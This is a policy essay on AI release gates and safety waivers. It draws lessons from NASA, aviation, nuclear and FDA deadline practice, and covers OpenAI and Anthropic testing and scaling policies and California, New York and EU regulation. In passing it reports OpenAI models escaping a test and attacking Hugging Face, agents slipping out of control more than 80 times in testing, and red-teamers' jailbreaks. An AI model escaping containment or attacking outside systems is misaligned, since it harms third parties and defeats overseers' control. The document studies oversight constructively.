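The Board also wanted to take the authority to grant waivers away from the people responsible for meeting the schedule. According to Warwick, Board member Stephen Turcotte said when the report came out, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." The Board's model was the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which grants few waivers. A programme manager there cannot relax a requirement unless two other bodies agree: the one that owns the technical rules and the one that checks compliance.

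### Problems closed without a cause

A register of waivers will still miss a fault that people accept without understanding it, as happened recently with Boeing's Starliner capsule. Three thrusters failed on its second uncrewed flight, in May 2022. In June 2024 it carried two astronauts to the International Space Station, and more propulsion trouble left it briefly unable to manoeuvre as it approached. The crew regained control and docked, but eventually came home in another company's capsule. NASA (2026) put the flight in its most serious class of mishap.

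NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, published the findings in February 2026. He said investigators of the two uncrewed flights had often stopped at the immediate cause, applied a fix, or "accepted the issue as an unexplained anomaly" (NASASpaceflight, 2026). Some investigations had got even the immediate cause wrong. NASA still did not know the root cause of the 2024 failures, and Isaacman said it would fly no more crews on Starliner until it did (Central Florida Public Media, 2026).

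Without knowing the root cause, nobody can say whether a fuller inquiry in 2022 would have prevented the trouble in 2024. But NASA put a crew on board without properly explaining the earlier failures, and that decision should be treated like a waiver, with a name, a reason and a review date. AI companies will often face the same situation, because engineers can frequently stop a model from misbehaving in a test without knowing why it did so.

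### Waivers with an end date

Airlines decide in advance, with no passengers waiting, which faults an aircraft may fly with. The US Federal Aviation Administration publishes a master list for each type of aircraft, and each airline writes its own minimum equipment list, which may be stricter but not looser. Anything that affects airworthiness and is not on the list has to work. A listed item may stay broken for a fixed time: three days in category B, ten in category C, 120 in category D, and a limit set item by item in category A. Many entries also require a compensating measure, such as an extra check before each flight. An airline can get permission to grant itself one extension of a category B or C deadline, but it must tell the regulator within 24 hours. When several items are broken, the airline and crew also have to consider how the faults combine.

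An AI company could write a similar list for minor lapses, such as a test report that arrives two days late. The method works only for faults that someone has foreseen and studied. A safeguard that lets through twice the permitted number of attacks should not be on the list.

US federal agencies keep a "plan of action and milestones" for fixing weaknesses in their computer systems, and an authorizing official reads it before accepting the risk. The plan lists each open weakness with the office responsible, the resources needed to fix it and a due date. The White House budget office's 2001 instructions told agencies never to change the first date they entered. Agencies record delays separately, so a reader can see how far the work has slipped. But when the due date passes, the system keeps running unless an official steps in.

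The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has a procedure for cases in which obeying a rule may do more harm than good. A reactor's licence can require the operator to shut down within hours if a safety pump has been out of service for too long. A shutdown puts some strain on the plant, so if the repair is nearly finished, the NRC can decline to enforce the rule for a short, stated period. The operator may ask by telephone but must follow up with a written justification, normally within two working days. The NRC can still penalise any mistake that caused the problem. The Davis-Besse decision fell outside this procedure, but a two-day deadline for a written justification would have been just as useful there.

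An AI company could combine these rules. Access would end automatically on the expiry date, as it does in the hospital waiver, and the register would keep the original date after any renewal. Each renewal would require new test results and a more senior signature than the last. The company could also cap the number of waivers, much as Google's error budgets cap failures. After a third waiver of the same rule in a year, for instance, the board would have to change the rule openly or stop granting exceptions to it.

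### What a reviewer should count

Suppose a company made 20 releases in a year and recorded 15 failed gates. It waived 12 of the failures and held back the other three releases until engineers fixed them. By the end of the year, nine of the 12 waivers had reached their original expiry dates. The company had closed four on time and renewed four. The ninth had expired without anyone noticing, and the product was still in use. One of the renewed waivers had since closed, so seven were still open.

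| Measure | How to calculate it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Waivers per release | Waivers granted ÷ releases | 12 ÷ 20 = 0.6 |
| Share renewed | Waivers renewed ÷ waivers that reached their original expiry date | 4 ÷ 9 = 44% |
| Share closed on time | Waivers closed by that date ÷ waivers that reached it | 4 ÷ 9 = 44% |
| Median age | Middle value of the ages of all open waivers (here 20, 45, 70, 140, 210, 260 and 330 days) | 140 days |
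| Share of failures waived | Waivers granted ÷ failed gates | 12 ÷ 15 = 80% |

The second and third measures leave out waivers that have not yet reached their expiry dates. If the company divided its four renewals by all 12 waivers, it would report 33% instead of 44%, and it could lower the figure further by granting new waivers in December.

The last number is the most informative, because it shows that four out of five failures at this company led to a waiver. With only 15 failures, the 95% interval runs from about 55% to 93%, but even at the low end the company goes ahead more often than not. Either the tests are flagging unimportant problems or the approvers are waiving important ones.

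To find out which, a reviewer can start by checking what tests the waivers cover, when they were granted, and who signed them. If ten of the 12 concern one test, the reviewer should examine that test first. Engineers who don't know which failures the company waived can then reread the test's results. If they judge most of the failures harmless, the company should repair the test or change its pass mark for later releases. If the waivers are spread over many tests but cluster in the last days before a launch, or under one executive's signature, the gate is probably too weak. The reviewer can also look at the three releases that the company held back. If their failures were no worse than the ones it waived, something other than risk decided which releases went ahead.

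Even if none of the 12 releases caused harm, that would be weak evidence that the waivers were safe. A company that relied on this record would be repeating the shuttle managers' argument. If one waived release in ten led to a serious incident, there would still be a 28% chance of none in 12 releases.

Staff can also improve every figure in the table without making anything safer, as Marshall did when it asked Thiokol to close old problems. A waiver should therefore close only when the product passes the original test or the company withdraws the product, and someone whose deadline is not at stake should confirm this. The register should also count regraded results, rulings that a gate did not apply, and faults closed without a known cause. If waivers fall from 12 to two while "not applicable" rulings rise from one to 11, the company has only relabelled ten waivers.

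## Hold the gate when a deadline or a rival presses

The managers who waived Challenger's launch constraint had a flight schedule to keep. But accidents are weak evidence of how much schedules matter, because investigators rarely study the rushed launches that went well. Drug approvals are better evidence, because the FDA has reviewed hundreds of drugs under fixed deadlines and its records show which ones later proved dangerous.

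### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay the FDA fees, and in return the agency promises to decide most applications by a deadline. The deadline is six months for priority drugs. For other drugs, it was 12 months at first and ten after 1997. If the FDA missed its targets, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars for staff. The FDA can meet the deadline by refusing a drug, so the law doesn't oblige it to approve a bad one.

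In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter of Harvard, with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, published a study of drugs approved since the law took effect. Of the drugs approved shortly before a deadline, 14% later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on an American label, compared with 3% of the rest. The FDA objected at once. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reports that the agency could not reproduce the figures, and that Douglas Throckmorton, one of its officials, said it approves most new drugs at or just before the deadline.

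Carpenter published a correction in July. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, the new rates were 15% for 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% for 226 others. He admitted missing four or five black box warnings but said the FDA's own records had missed "a whole bunch" too. After the correction, the rate for drugs approved near a deadline was three times the rate for the others, down from nearly five times. Those rates represent only about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few more errors could change the result a good deal. Carpenter and the FDA also seem to have disagreed about which approvals were close to a deadline, since the study put little more than a quarter of its drugs in that group.

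*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2011) used a longer run of data and examined timing and safety separately. Under the six-month limit, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth, and the rate fell nearly twelvefold by the eighth month. There was no such peak before the law.

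Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new black box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal, after adjusting for the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience. Carpenter and colleagues suspect that reviewers short of time skimp on the last steps, such as writing the label and planning how to manage known risks.

Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli also disputed this in *Time Enough for Safety*. (Nardinelli was the FDA economist who had challenged the 2008 study.) They found errors in the data and obvious variables missing from the analysis. After they corrected both, the link between deadlines and safety was neither robust nor statistically significant. A false link could arise because a drug approved long after its deadline may have gone back to the company for more trials. It would then have fewer unexpected safety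 problems, even if nobody had rushed the other drugs.

Neither side of that dispute is neutral, so a study of deadlines that nobody imposed is especially useful. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that December accounts for 15% of American drug approvals and 21% of those in a group of European and Asian countries. An even spread would give 8.3%. The FDA's reporting year ends in September, so an annual quota can't explain the December rush. Regulators appear to be trying to finish pending work before the holidays.

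Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reported side effects than comparable drugs, and the excess was larger in unusually busy Decembers. Cohen and colleagues checked whether December's drugs were more novel, or whether companies had timed their applications for the rush, and found no sign of either. The European estimate is statistically significant by the usual standard, but the American estimate on its own falls just short. The number of reported side effects also depends on how many people take a drug and who reports, although the American result held after correcting for market size.

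They estimate that rushed reviews cause 1,400 to 9,000 deaths a year. That estimate is much less certain than the pattern behind it, because it counts each excess report of a death as a death caused by a rushed review, when a report shows only that someone suspected the drug. They also could not count the patients whom faster approvals had helped.

Deadlines clearly affect when regulators make decisions and probably make some of those decisions worse, though how much worse is still disputed. The likely reason is that a delay or a refusal brings complaints at once, while the harm from a bad approval may take years to appear. AI chief executives face the same imbalance, but they usually choose the launch date themselves and can move it.

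### Testing time at OpenAI

OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) states that the company could deploy only models that scored "medium" or below for risk once safeguards were in place. That rule did not specify how long the tests had to take.

GPT-4o launched in May of that year. In July the Washington Post reported, in an article reprinted in the Sun Journal, that testers had compressed their tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet a date set by OpenAI's leaders. "We basically failed at the process," said one of the three people who spoke to the newspaper anonymously. Staff had complained about the pace, and the company had sent invitations to a launch party before the testing began.

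OpenAI answered that it "didn't cut corners" but recognised that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of its testing team said a week had been enough, though the timing was "squeezed" and this was not the best way to do it. The team had rehearsed the tests and booked human evaluators in several cities. It had also agreed with Mira Murati and other leaders in April that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of the model that the team had already tested.

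Other companies should copy the fallback. With it, a company that fails a test loses a somewhat better product instead of the whole launch, so people have less reason to explain away a bad result. But it can't help with a danger that takes longer than a week to find. Even the employees who complained had expected GPT-4o to pass, so the episode is evidence of a rushed process, not of a dangerous release.

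OpenAI promised to allow more time for testing in future. But in April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers now had days instead of months. According to City AM's summary of the report, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, they sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. One tester said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less." OpenAI replied that it still put safety first, and pointed to automated tests and to testing on nearly final versions of its models.

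That reply is partly right. Automated tests can do overnight what once took people weeks, so the number of days alone is a poor measure of how thorough a test was. Time matters more when people are looking for a weakness that nobody has described yet. Testers hired by OpenAI spent 1,375 hours on GPT-5.3-Codex and found six jailbreaks that worked on every test prompt, or about one every 230 hours. If such jailbreaks turned up at a steady rate, a team with only 100 hours would have a 65% chance of finding none. A clean result from a short test is therefore much weaker evidence of safety than one from a long test, though any failure the short test finds is just as real.

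Outside evaluators are often short of time too. The longest continuous access any of them had to an OpenAI model before release was between two and three weeks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July that evaluators sometimes got days instead of weeks. Many also shared one connection with other testers and hit its usage limit before they could finish.

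It is hard to tell whether this is getting worse. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list of published access times, miclchen warns that many companies' testing periods are unknown, and that an evaluator who gets access seven days before launch may not have seven days to work. The rules also don't settle how much time is enough. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the European Union's code of practice for AI developers calls for "appropriate" access without explaining what that means in practice. A 2026 American order calls for developers to give the government access for "up to 30 days" before they share a model with other partners, but R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* notes that the request is voluntary.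 Thirty days is also a maximum, so two days of access would satisfy the order.

Haste can also make the test itself dangerous. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a reprinted New York Times investigation, reports that two OpenAI employees warned top executives about weak security months before the company's models escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face. Executives told them that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release its models on time. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on the problems people report. Nobody can be sure that a slower test would have contained the models, but the rush to meet a deadline compromised the testing before there was a result to waive.

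### Anthropic's promise to pause

OpenAI shortened its tests but left its rule unchanged. Anthropic published each new version of its rule, so outsiders can see how its commitment changed.

The first version of the policy, from September 2023, committed Anthropic to pause if its safeguards weren't ready. That commitment was conditional from the start, though many readers thought it was firm. GovAI traces the history of its escape clause, which at first covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the clause to let it lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. In that case Anthropic would also press the US government to act.

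Anthropic made the next important change on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards called ASL-3. These included a security standard meant to prevent theft of the model. The only insiders the standard had excluded from its scope were highly sophisticated employees working for a foreign state. The change extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and anyone compromised by a state.

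Anthropic argued that the danger at this level came from large numbers of people getting an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. It also argued that employees added little risk because few of them could steal the model. The first claim is plausible, but the second is weaker because one thief could give an unguarded copy to a great many people. The timing is also awkward, since Anthropic didn't say in its explanation whether it could have met the old standard. If it couldn't, it changed a gate that its next model was about to fail, but if it could, the change made no difference to the release.

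Version 3.0, in February 2026, dropped the promise to pause unilaterally. Anthropic argues that the risk to the world depends on what all developers do. If one stops to build safeguards and the others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace. The company that stopped would also lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models, and everyone could end up less safe. So Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

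Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, gave another reason. According to GovAI, he said the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous threshold, because doing so would trigger very expensive protections or even a pause. This is a serious problem for any hard gate. The results of capability tests are often ambiguous, and the more serious the consequences of a bad result, the harder people will look for a harmless reading of it. However, Karnofsky has not identified a result that Anthropic misread because of this incentive.

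Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote GovAI's analysis, first reacted badly to the new version, worrying that it made Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps regulators, while a report that admits to high risk and defends the release anyway will attract much less attention. A pause would also have shown governments that a leading company took the danger seriously. They feared that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules. They also argued that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should push harder for it.

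They eventually took a more favourable view, mainly because they valued the new Risk Reports, which also cover some models in internal use, and a published roadmap of safety goals. The loss of the promise worried them less than others, partly because they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause and partly because the escape clause had always made the promise conditional. They thought it better to be honest about such limits than to leave in place a promise the company would not keep. Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards but gave up its commitment to stronger ones later, such as security good enough to keep out a foreign state.

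That is a large loss, because the threat of a pause had been useful even though no pause ever happened. Anthropic itself says the policy succeeded in forcing work forward, because staff had to finish the ASL-3 protections before a model needed them. The roadmap is supposed to have the same effect, but its goals are "not hard commitments".

The collective-action argument is strongest when a company's model adds little to what attackers can already get elsewhere. It also relies on the claim that the world is safer with this company in the lead, which every developer can believe about itself. Anthropic could have addressed the argument and still kept its promise to pause, by letting the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust sign a waiver for a particular model that stated which rival made a pause pointless and why. People would still have been tempted to exaggerate the rival's recklessness,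 as they were under the old escape clause, but the waiver would have expired and the rule would have applied again to the next model.

### What a rival's conduct allows

OpenAI kept its rule and added a way to relax it. The *Preparedness Framework* lets OpenAI lower its requirements in an area where it can rigorously confirm that another developer has produced a system with High or Critical capabilities without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, sharing information to support this claim.

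Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy has three commitments about competitors, and they work in the other direction:

| Clause | When it applies | What the company may or must do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: careless rival | It has confirmed that a rival has a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | May lower its safeguards, on three conditions |
| Anthropic: clear lead | It has or will soon have a highly capable model, with clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Must delay until it has a strong argument for safety or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
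| Anthropic: careful rivals | It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for safety | Must delay until its own protection is at least as good |
| Anthropic: better safeguard elsewhere | It has strong evidence that a competitor's safeguard is much better and would cost it no more to adopt | Must make a significant effort to match it, but need not delay |

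("Highly capable" here means able to fit two years of recent AI progress into one.)

If OpenAI can't establish what a rival is doing, it leaves its safeguards unchanged, whereas Anthropic in the same position has no duty to delay. Since AI companies know little about each other's unreleased models, this difference could decide many cases. Anthropic's clauses also don't cover what may be the most common situation, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic then has no clear lead and its rivals are not all careful, so neither of its promises to delay applies.

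Suppose the company in the invented example has a rival whose safeguard lets through 5% of attacks. Under a clause like OpenAI's, the company could announce that it was raising its limit from 1% to 3%. Its model, which lets through 2.1%, would then pass and still be safer than the rival's. Under clauses like Anthropic's, the company would be free of any promise to delay because its rival was careless, but executives who relied heavily on the comparison would need the board and the trustees to approve the risk report.

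OpenAI's third condition is only as strict as the worst competitor's safeguards. If someone publishes a dangerous model's weights with no safeguards, almost any safeguard is more protective. The main constraint is then the first condition, which OpenAI judges itself. A company can also truthfully find that its own release adds little to the total risk while five others find the same. The combined increase may be large, and none of the companies has to count it.

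### Releases that companies held back

Companies sometimes delay a release despite pressure to launch. OpenAI planned to publish a model's weights in July 2025, but Sam Altman postponed the release a few days beforehand. He wanted more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas, and pointed out that the company could not take the weights back once they were out. OpenAI released the model on 5 August. The company's framework required it to assess the danger, but Altman did not say that the model had failed a test or that a rule prevented the launch, so the delay seems to have been his choice.

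Anthropic's leaders also chose to restrict the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, although the company's policy did not require it. The company cited a leap in the model's hacking ability and gave the model only to selected organisations, which used it to secure their software. Version 3.0 of the policy had no threshold for cyberattacks, and GovAI had noticed two months before the release that Anthropic had removed references to them without explaining why. In June the company offered a model of the same class to everyone, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

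OpenAI launched GPT-4o on time but held back some audio and video features for more safety work, which again looks like a decision rather than a rule. Astra is the clearest case of a written rule being applied. OpenAI paused some training and internal use in August 2026 because it could not rule out the Critical level, at which its framework requires a halt.

In the three discretionary cases, the companies gave up fairly little by holding back. OpenAI was going to give the open-weight model away, Anthropic could still supply Mythos Preview to some customers, and GPT-4o went on sale without the missing features. OpenAI probably gave up the most in the Astra pause, which interrupted work on its next main model. Four cases can't establish a pattern, but these are what one would expect if good judgement is enough when a company has little to lose from a delay and a rule is needed when it has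 a lot to lose.

Outsiders also see a skewed sample, because companies like to announce delays that make them look responsible, while a failure that engineers repair before anyone sets a release date leaves no public trace. More holds may be coming. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported in late November that staff at both companies were alarmed about models they had not yet released. More than two dozen people told her that control over AI was falling dangerously behind its power. Their concerns will delay a release only if someone with the authority to stop it shares them, or if the model fails a gate that is hard to waive.

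### Making a gate harder to push aside

The easiest protection is to make a failed test less disruptive. A company can announce a launch date only after the model has passed, or at least leave time before the date for one repair and one full retest. In the invented example, engineers needed three weeks to block the trick behind most of the successful attacks, and the launch was six days away. If managers had scheduled the test five weeks before the launch, they could have repaired the safeguard, retested it and kept the date. Sales staff can help by writing contracts that start when the model passes.

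When a rush is unavoidable, Cohen and colleagues suggest a "holding tank" for drugs approved just before a deadline. Regulators would review each one again after the deadline before allowing it onto the market. An AI company could do the same with any pass granted in the last few days before a launch. It would delay releasing a model's weights until the second review was finished. It might launch a hosted model on time, since a hosted model can be withdrawn, but only if the second reviewers had the power to withdraw it.

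Gates also need protection from rewrites timed to suit a release. Anthropic's board must approve changes to its policy, a stricter requirement than OpenAI's, but Anthropic promises only to publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect. A company could therefore loosen a rule and release a model under it the same day. A better rule would apply looser gates only to models whose testing begins after the change, with at least, say, 90 days' notice. Stricter gates could apply at once. If the old rule proved plainly wrong for a model already in testing, the company would have to sign a waiver for that model, which is quicker than rewriting the rule and leaves it in place.

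Public promises help less than the companies that make them hope. Anthropic's promise to pause made a breach embarrassing, but Anthropic still revised it, and by Karnofsky's account the promise made bad results harder to admit. A company is more likely to keep a less demanding promise, such as publishing every failed score within a week and waiting at least 14 days after a failure before any release. These commitments would be less of a burden than an open-ended pause, so testers would be under less pressure to find a passing result. Outsiders could also easily check whether the company had complied.

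None of this removes a company's fear of losing to a less careful rival. Drug companies have that fear too, but no American rival can get ahead by skipping the FDA's review, so they press for faster review rather than an exemption. AI companies have no such assurance. California's law makes each developer follow its own framework, so a careless developer can write a weaker one and a careful developer can then copy it. A regulator can still relax a shared rule, as the NRC did when it let Davis-Besse run past the inspection deadline. But a company that knows its rivals must pass the same test loses its best excuse for failing it, which is one reason Anthropic wants third parties to judge every leading developer's case for safety.

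## Let outsiders check the decisions

Outsiders can challenge a waiver only if they learn of it. As of December 2026, a California law and a European code give them some of the information they need, and a New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027. All three rely heavily on rules that each company writes for itself.

### California enforces a company's own framework

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its main duties on developers that earn more than $500 million a year and have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations. Such a developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new model, it must also publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and state how far outside evaluators took part. (A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people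 or cause more than $1 billion in damage.)

A developer that breaks its own framework, or misleads the public about whether it complies, faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Even for the smallest company that the main duties cover, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue.

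The law sets no pass mark of its own, so a company takes on more legal risk by writing a strict framework than a vague one. A company that promises never to release a model whose safeguard lets through more than 1% of attacks risks a penalty for releasing one that lets through 2.1%. It could legally release the same model if its framework let the chief executive accept any residual risk.

A company also has 30 days to publish a changed framework and its reasons for the change, so it could release a model under a looser rule weeks before explaining it. The law doesn't make clear whether the old version binds the company in the meantime. And a developer that reaches the same level of ability with less computing power falls outside the law, however dangerous its model is. From January 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update these definitions.

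SB 53 bars companies from punishing certain employees for reporting a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority or a colleague with the power to investigate. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

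These protections cover only employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. Other engineers have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, and legislators removed contractors from the bill before it passed. SB 53 also doesn't protect conversations with outside evaluators. Tomek Korbak says OpenAI gave such a conversation as its reason for dismissing him. An employee who thinks a lawful waiver is unwise has nothing to report under the law unless the danger is severe enough to qualify by itself.

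### New York adds a regulator

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaces the original text with text much closer to California's law. Developers must publish a framework, comply with it and report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Act has no section on whistleblowers.

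The amendment weakened the record-keeping rule. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes an earlier bill that required a developer to keep an unredacted copy of its safety protocol, with the dates of all changes, for as long as the model was in use and for five years afterwards. Under the final text, as in California, a developer that redacts part of a published document must keep the redacted part for five years. This doesn't cover unpublished documents, so it doesn't require anyone to keep the record of a waiver.

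New York's law could still become the more useful of the two. It creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can make rules, including rules that require companies to report or publish additional information. That power looks broad enough for the office to require companies to report every override of their frameworks.

Federal officials may try to stop either state. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a December 2025 presidential order directing agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard". For pre-release testing, the federal government still relies on its voluntary 30-day request.

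### Europe asks for written reasons

The European Union's code requires more than either state law, but companies show most of the material only to officials. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A company that signs agrees to go ahead with a model only if it has found the model's systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and assess the model again. The Code has no waiver for an unacceptable risk. But the company writes and applies the criteria, so an executive who wants to launch can still conclude that 2.1% is acceptable.

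The company must justify that conclusion in detail in a Model Report. The report must also state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold and explain how the company decided, including any role outside evaluators played. The company must send the report to the EU's AI Office by the day of release, without redactions unless national security law requires them. If the Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 working days late, as long as it sends its reasons at once.

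The Code also requires companies to assign responsibility for these risks. A company can comply by having a board committee oversee them, the executives who run research or products manage them, and another executive, who has no products to launch, monitor them. The Code doesn't require the Model Report to name whoever approved the release.

The Code requires companies to keep their records of tests and safeguards for at least ten years after release. They must also keep track of key decisions and show them to the AI Office on request, but the Code doesn't say how long they must keep those records. At least once a year after releasing a model, a company must review how well it has followed its framework and list each breach with the reasons. Of all these rules, this one is closest to a register of waivers. However, the company doesn't have to send the review to the AI Office unprompted, and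 a waiver that the framework allows may not count as a breach.

Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that on 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, 3% is $300 million, 300 times California's maximum fine for one violation.

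Using those powers takes staff and information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler), and has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. But just before the powers took effect, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's rapporteur for the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of July's attack on Hugging Face from a company blog post.

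| | California | New York | EU Code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Fines possible since August 2026 |
| Who must receive the full reasons for a release | Nobody | Nobody | The AI Office |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Records the company must keep | Redacted text, for five years | Redacted text, for five years | Test and safeguard records, for ten years after release |
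| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Must publish each override | No | No | No |

Suppose all of these rules apply to the company in the invented example, which releases its failed model to 40 hospitals. In California it would have to publish a summary of its test results. It could write that the safeguard stopped about 98% of attacks and leave out that the limit was 99%. That might count as misleading, but the attorney general would have to notice the omission first. The AI Office would receive the company's reasons and could ask for the signed record. The public would have no right to learn who signed, what the tester objected to or when the waiver expires. A law could require companies to publish those facts without making them reveal how the attacks worked.

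### One company, two documents

Anthropic has two sets of rules. It presents its Frontier Compliance Framework, first published in December 2025, as its framework under SB 53, while its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. Critics object that the state can penalise only breaches of the less detailed document, because the more detailed promises are in the voluntary one.

Anthropic's stated reason is that the voluntary policy should describe what it considers best practice, even where that goes beyond or differs from the law. This is reasonable, because a company that could be penalised for missing any goal it published would soon publish only easy ones. But a reader who sees a strict rule in the voluntary policy may wrongly assume that it is legally enforceable.

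The voluntary policy and the legal framework may also be less separate than they look. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks, and the Responsible Scaling Policy arguably fits that description. The law also forbids materially misleading statements about how a company manages such risks, whichever document they appear in. Anthropic could therefore face a penalty if it said it had followed its voluntary policy when it knew it had not. It could avoid much of the confusion by marking which commitments in the voluntary policy also appear in the legal framework.

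OpenAI would find it harder to keep its two documents separate, because its compliance document relies on the *Preparedness Framework* for details of who decides.

### The terms on OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI accepted another outside check in October 2025, when it reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation controlled by the non-profit OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in their states, agreed not to oppose the change if OpenAI accepted certain terms.

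Under those terms, the Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation's board, and its chair may not be a director of the company. The committee can demand stronger safeguards or halt a release, even if the model has met the company's own thresholds. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits.

This gives the committee a clearer power to stop a launch than the *Preparedness Framework* describes, but the committee still has to hear of a problem in time. The attorneys general are even less directly involved. They can ask a court to enforce the terms, but they don't attend the meeting where someone decides to launch.

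### California sues OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company and the Foundation over the July attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain its models, and misled the public about how closely it controlled and monitored those tests. No court has ruled on these allegations.

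OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit seems to single the company out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI has made "an extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He cited the technical and independent reports it had published and its stronger safeguards, and said the company would keep working with Bonta's office.

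The two sides disagree most about openness. Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint puts the number OpenAI had disclosed publicly at 27. If both figures are right and count the same kind of event, the public knew about roughly a third of the incidents. Some of the others may have been minor, but outsiders can't judge that without a description of each. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas mostly with material that was already public, so even an official with legal powers may struggle to get a company's records.

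The complaint names the laws against unfair competition and public nuisance at its head, not SB 53. One likely reason is that a court can use those laws to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits, whereas SB 53 provides only for a penalty when a company breaks its framework. The fines could be small. The unfair competition law carries a fine of $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so 80 violations by two defendants would come to $400,000, though a court might count violations differently.

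The case could also affect what companies write down. A frank record that a safeguard failed would help a prosecutor show that executives knew of the danger, so a cautious lawyer may advise them to write less. A legal duty to keep decision records would counter that advice. Courts could also encourage companies to keep records by treating a careful one, made before the decision, as evidence of good faith.

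### Private checks

Private reviewers can examine decisions that the law keeps confidential, but the company usually controls what they see. Since October 2024, Anthropic's policy has provided for an outside reviewer to check, about once a year, whether the company followed its main procedures. The reviewer could find that executives had approved a model without telling the board but, like the FDA's appeal board in the eteplirsen case, would not judge whether the approval was wise.

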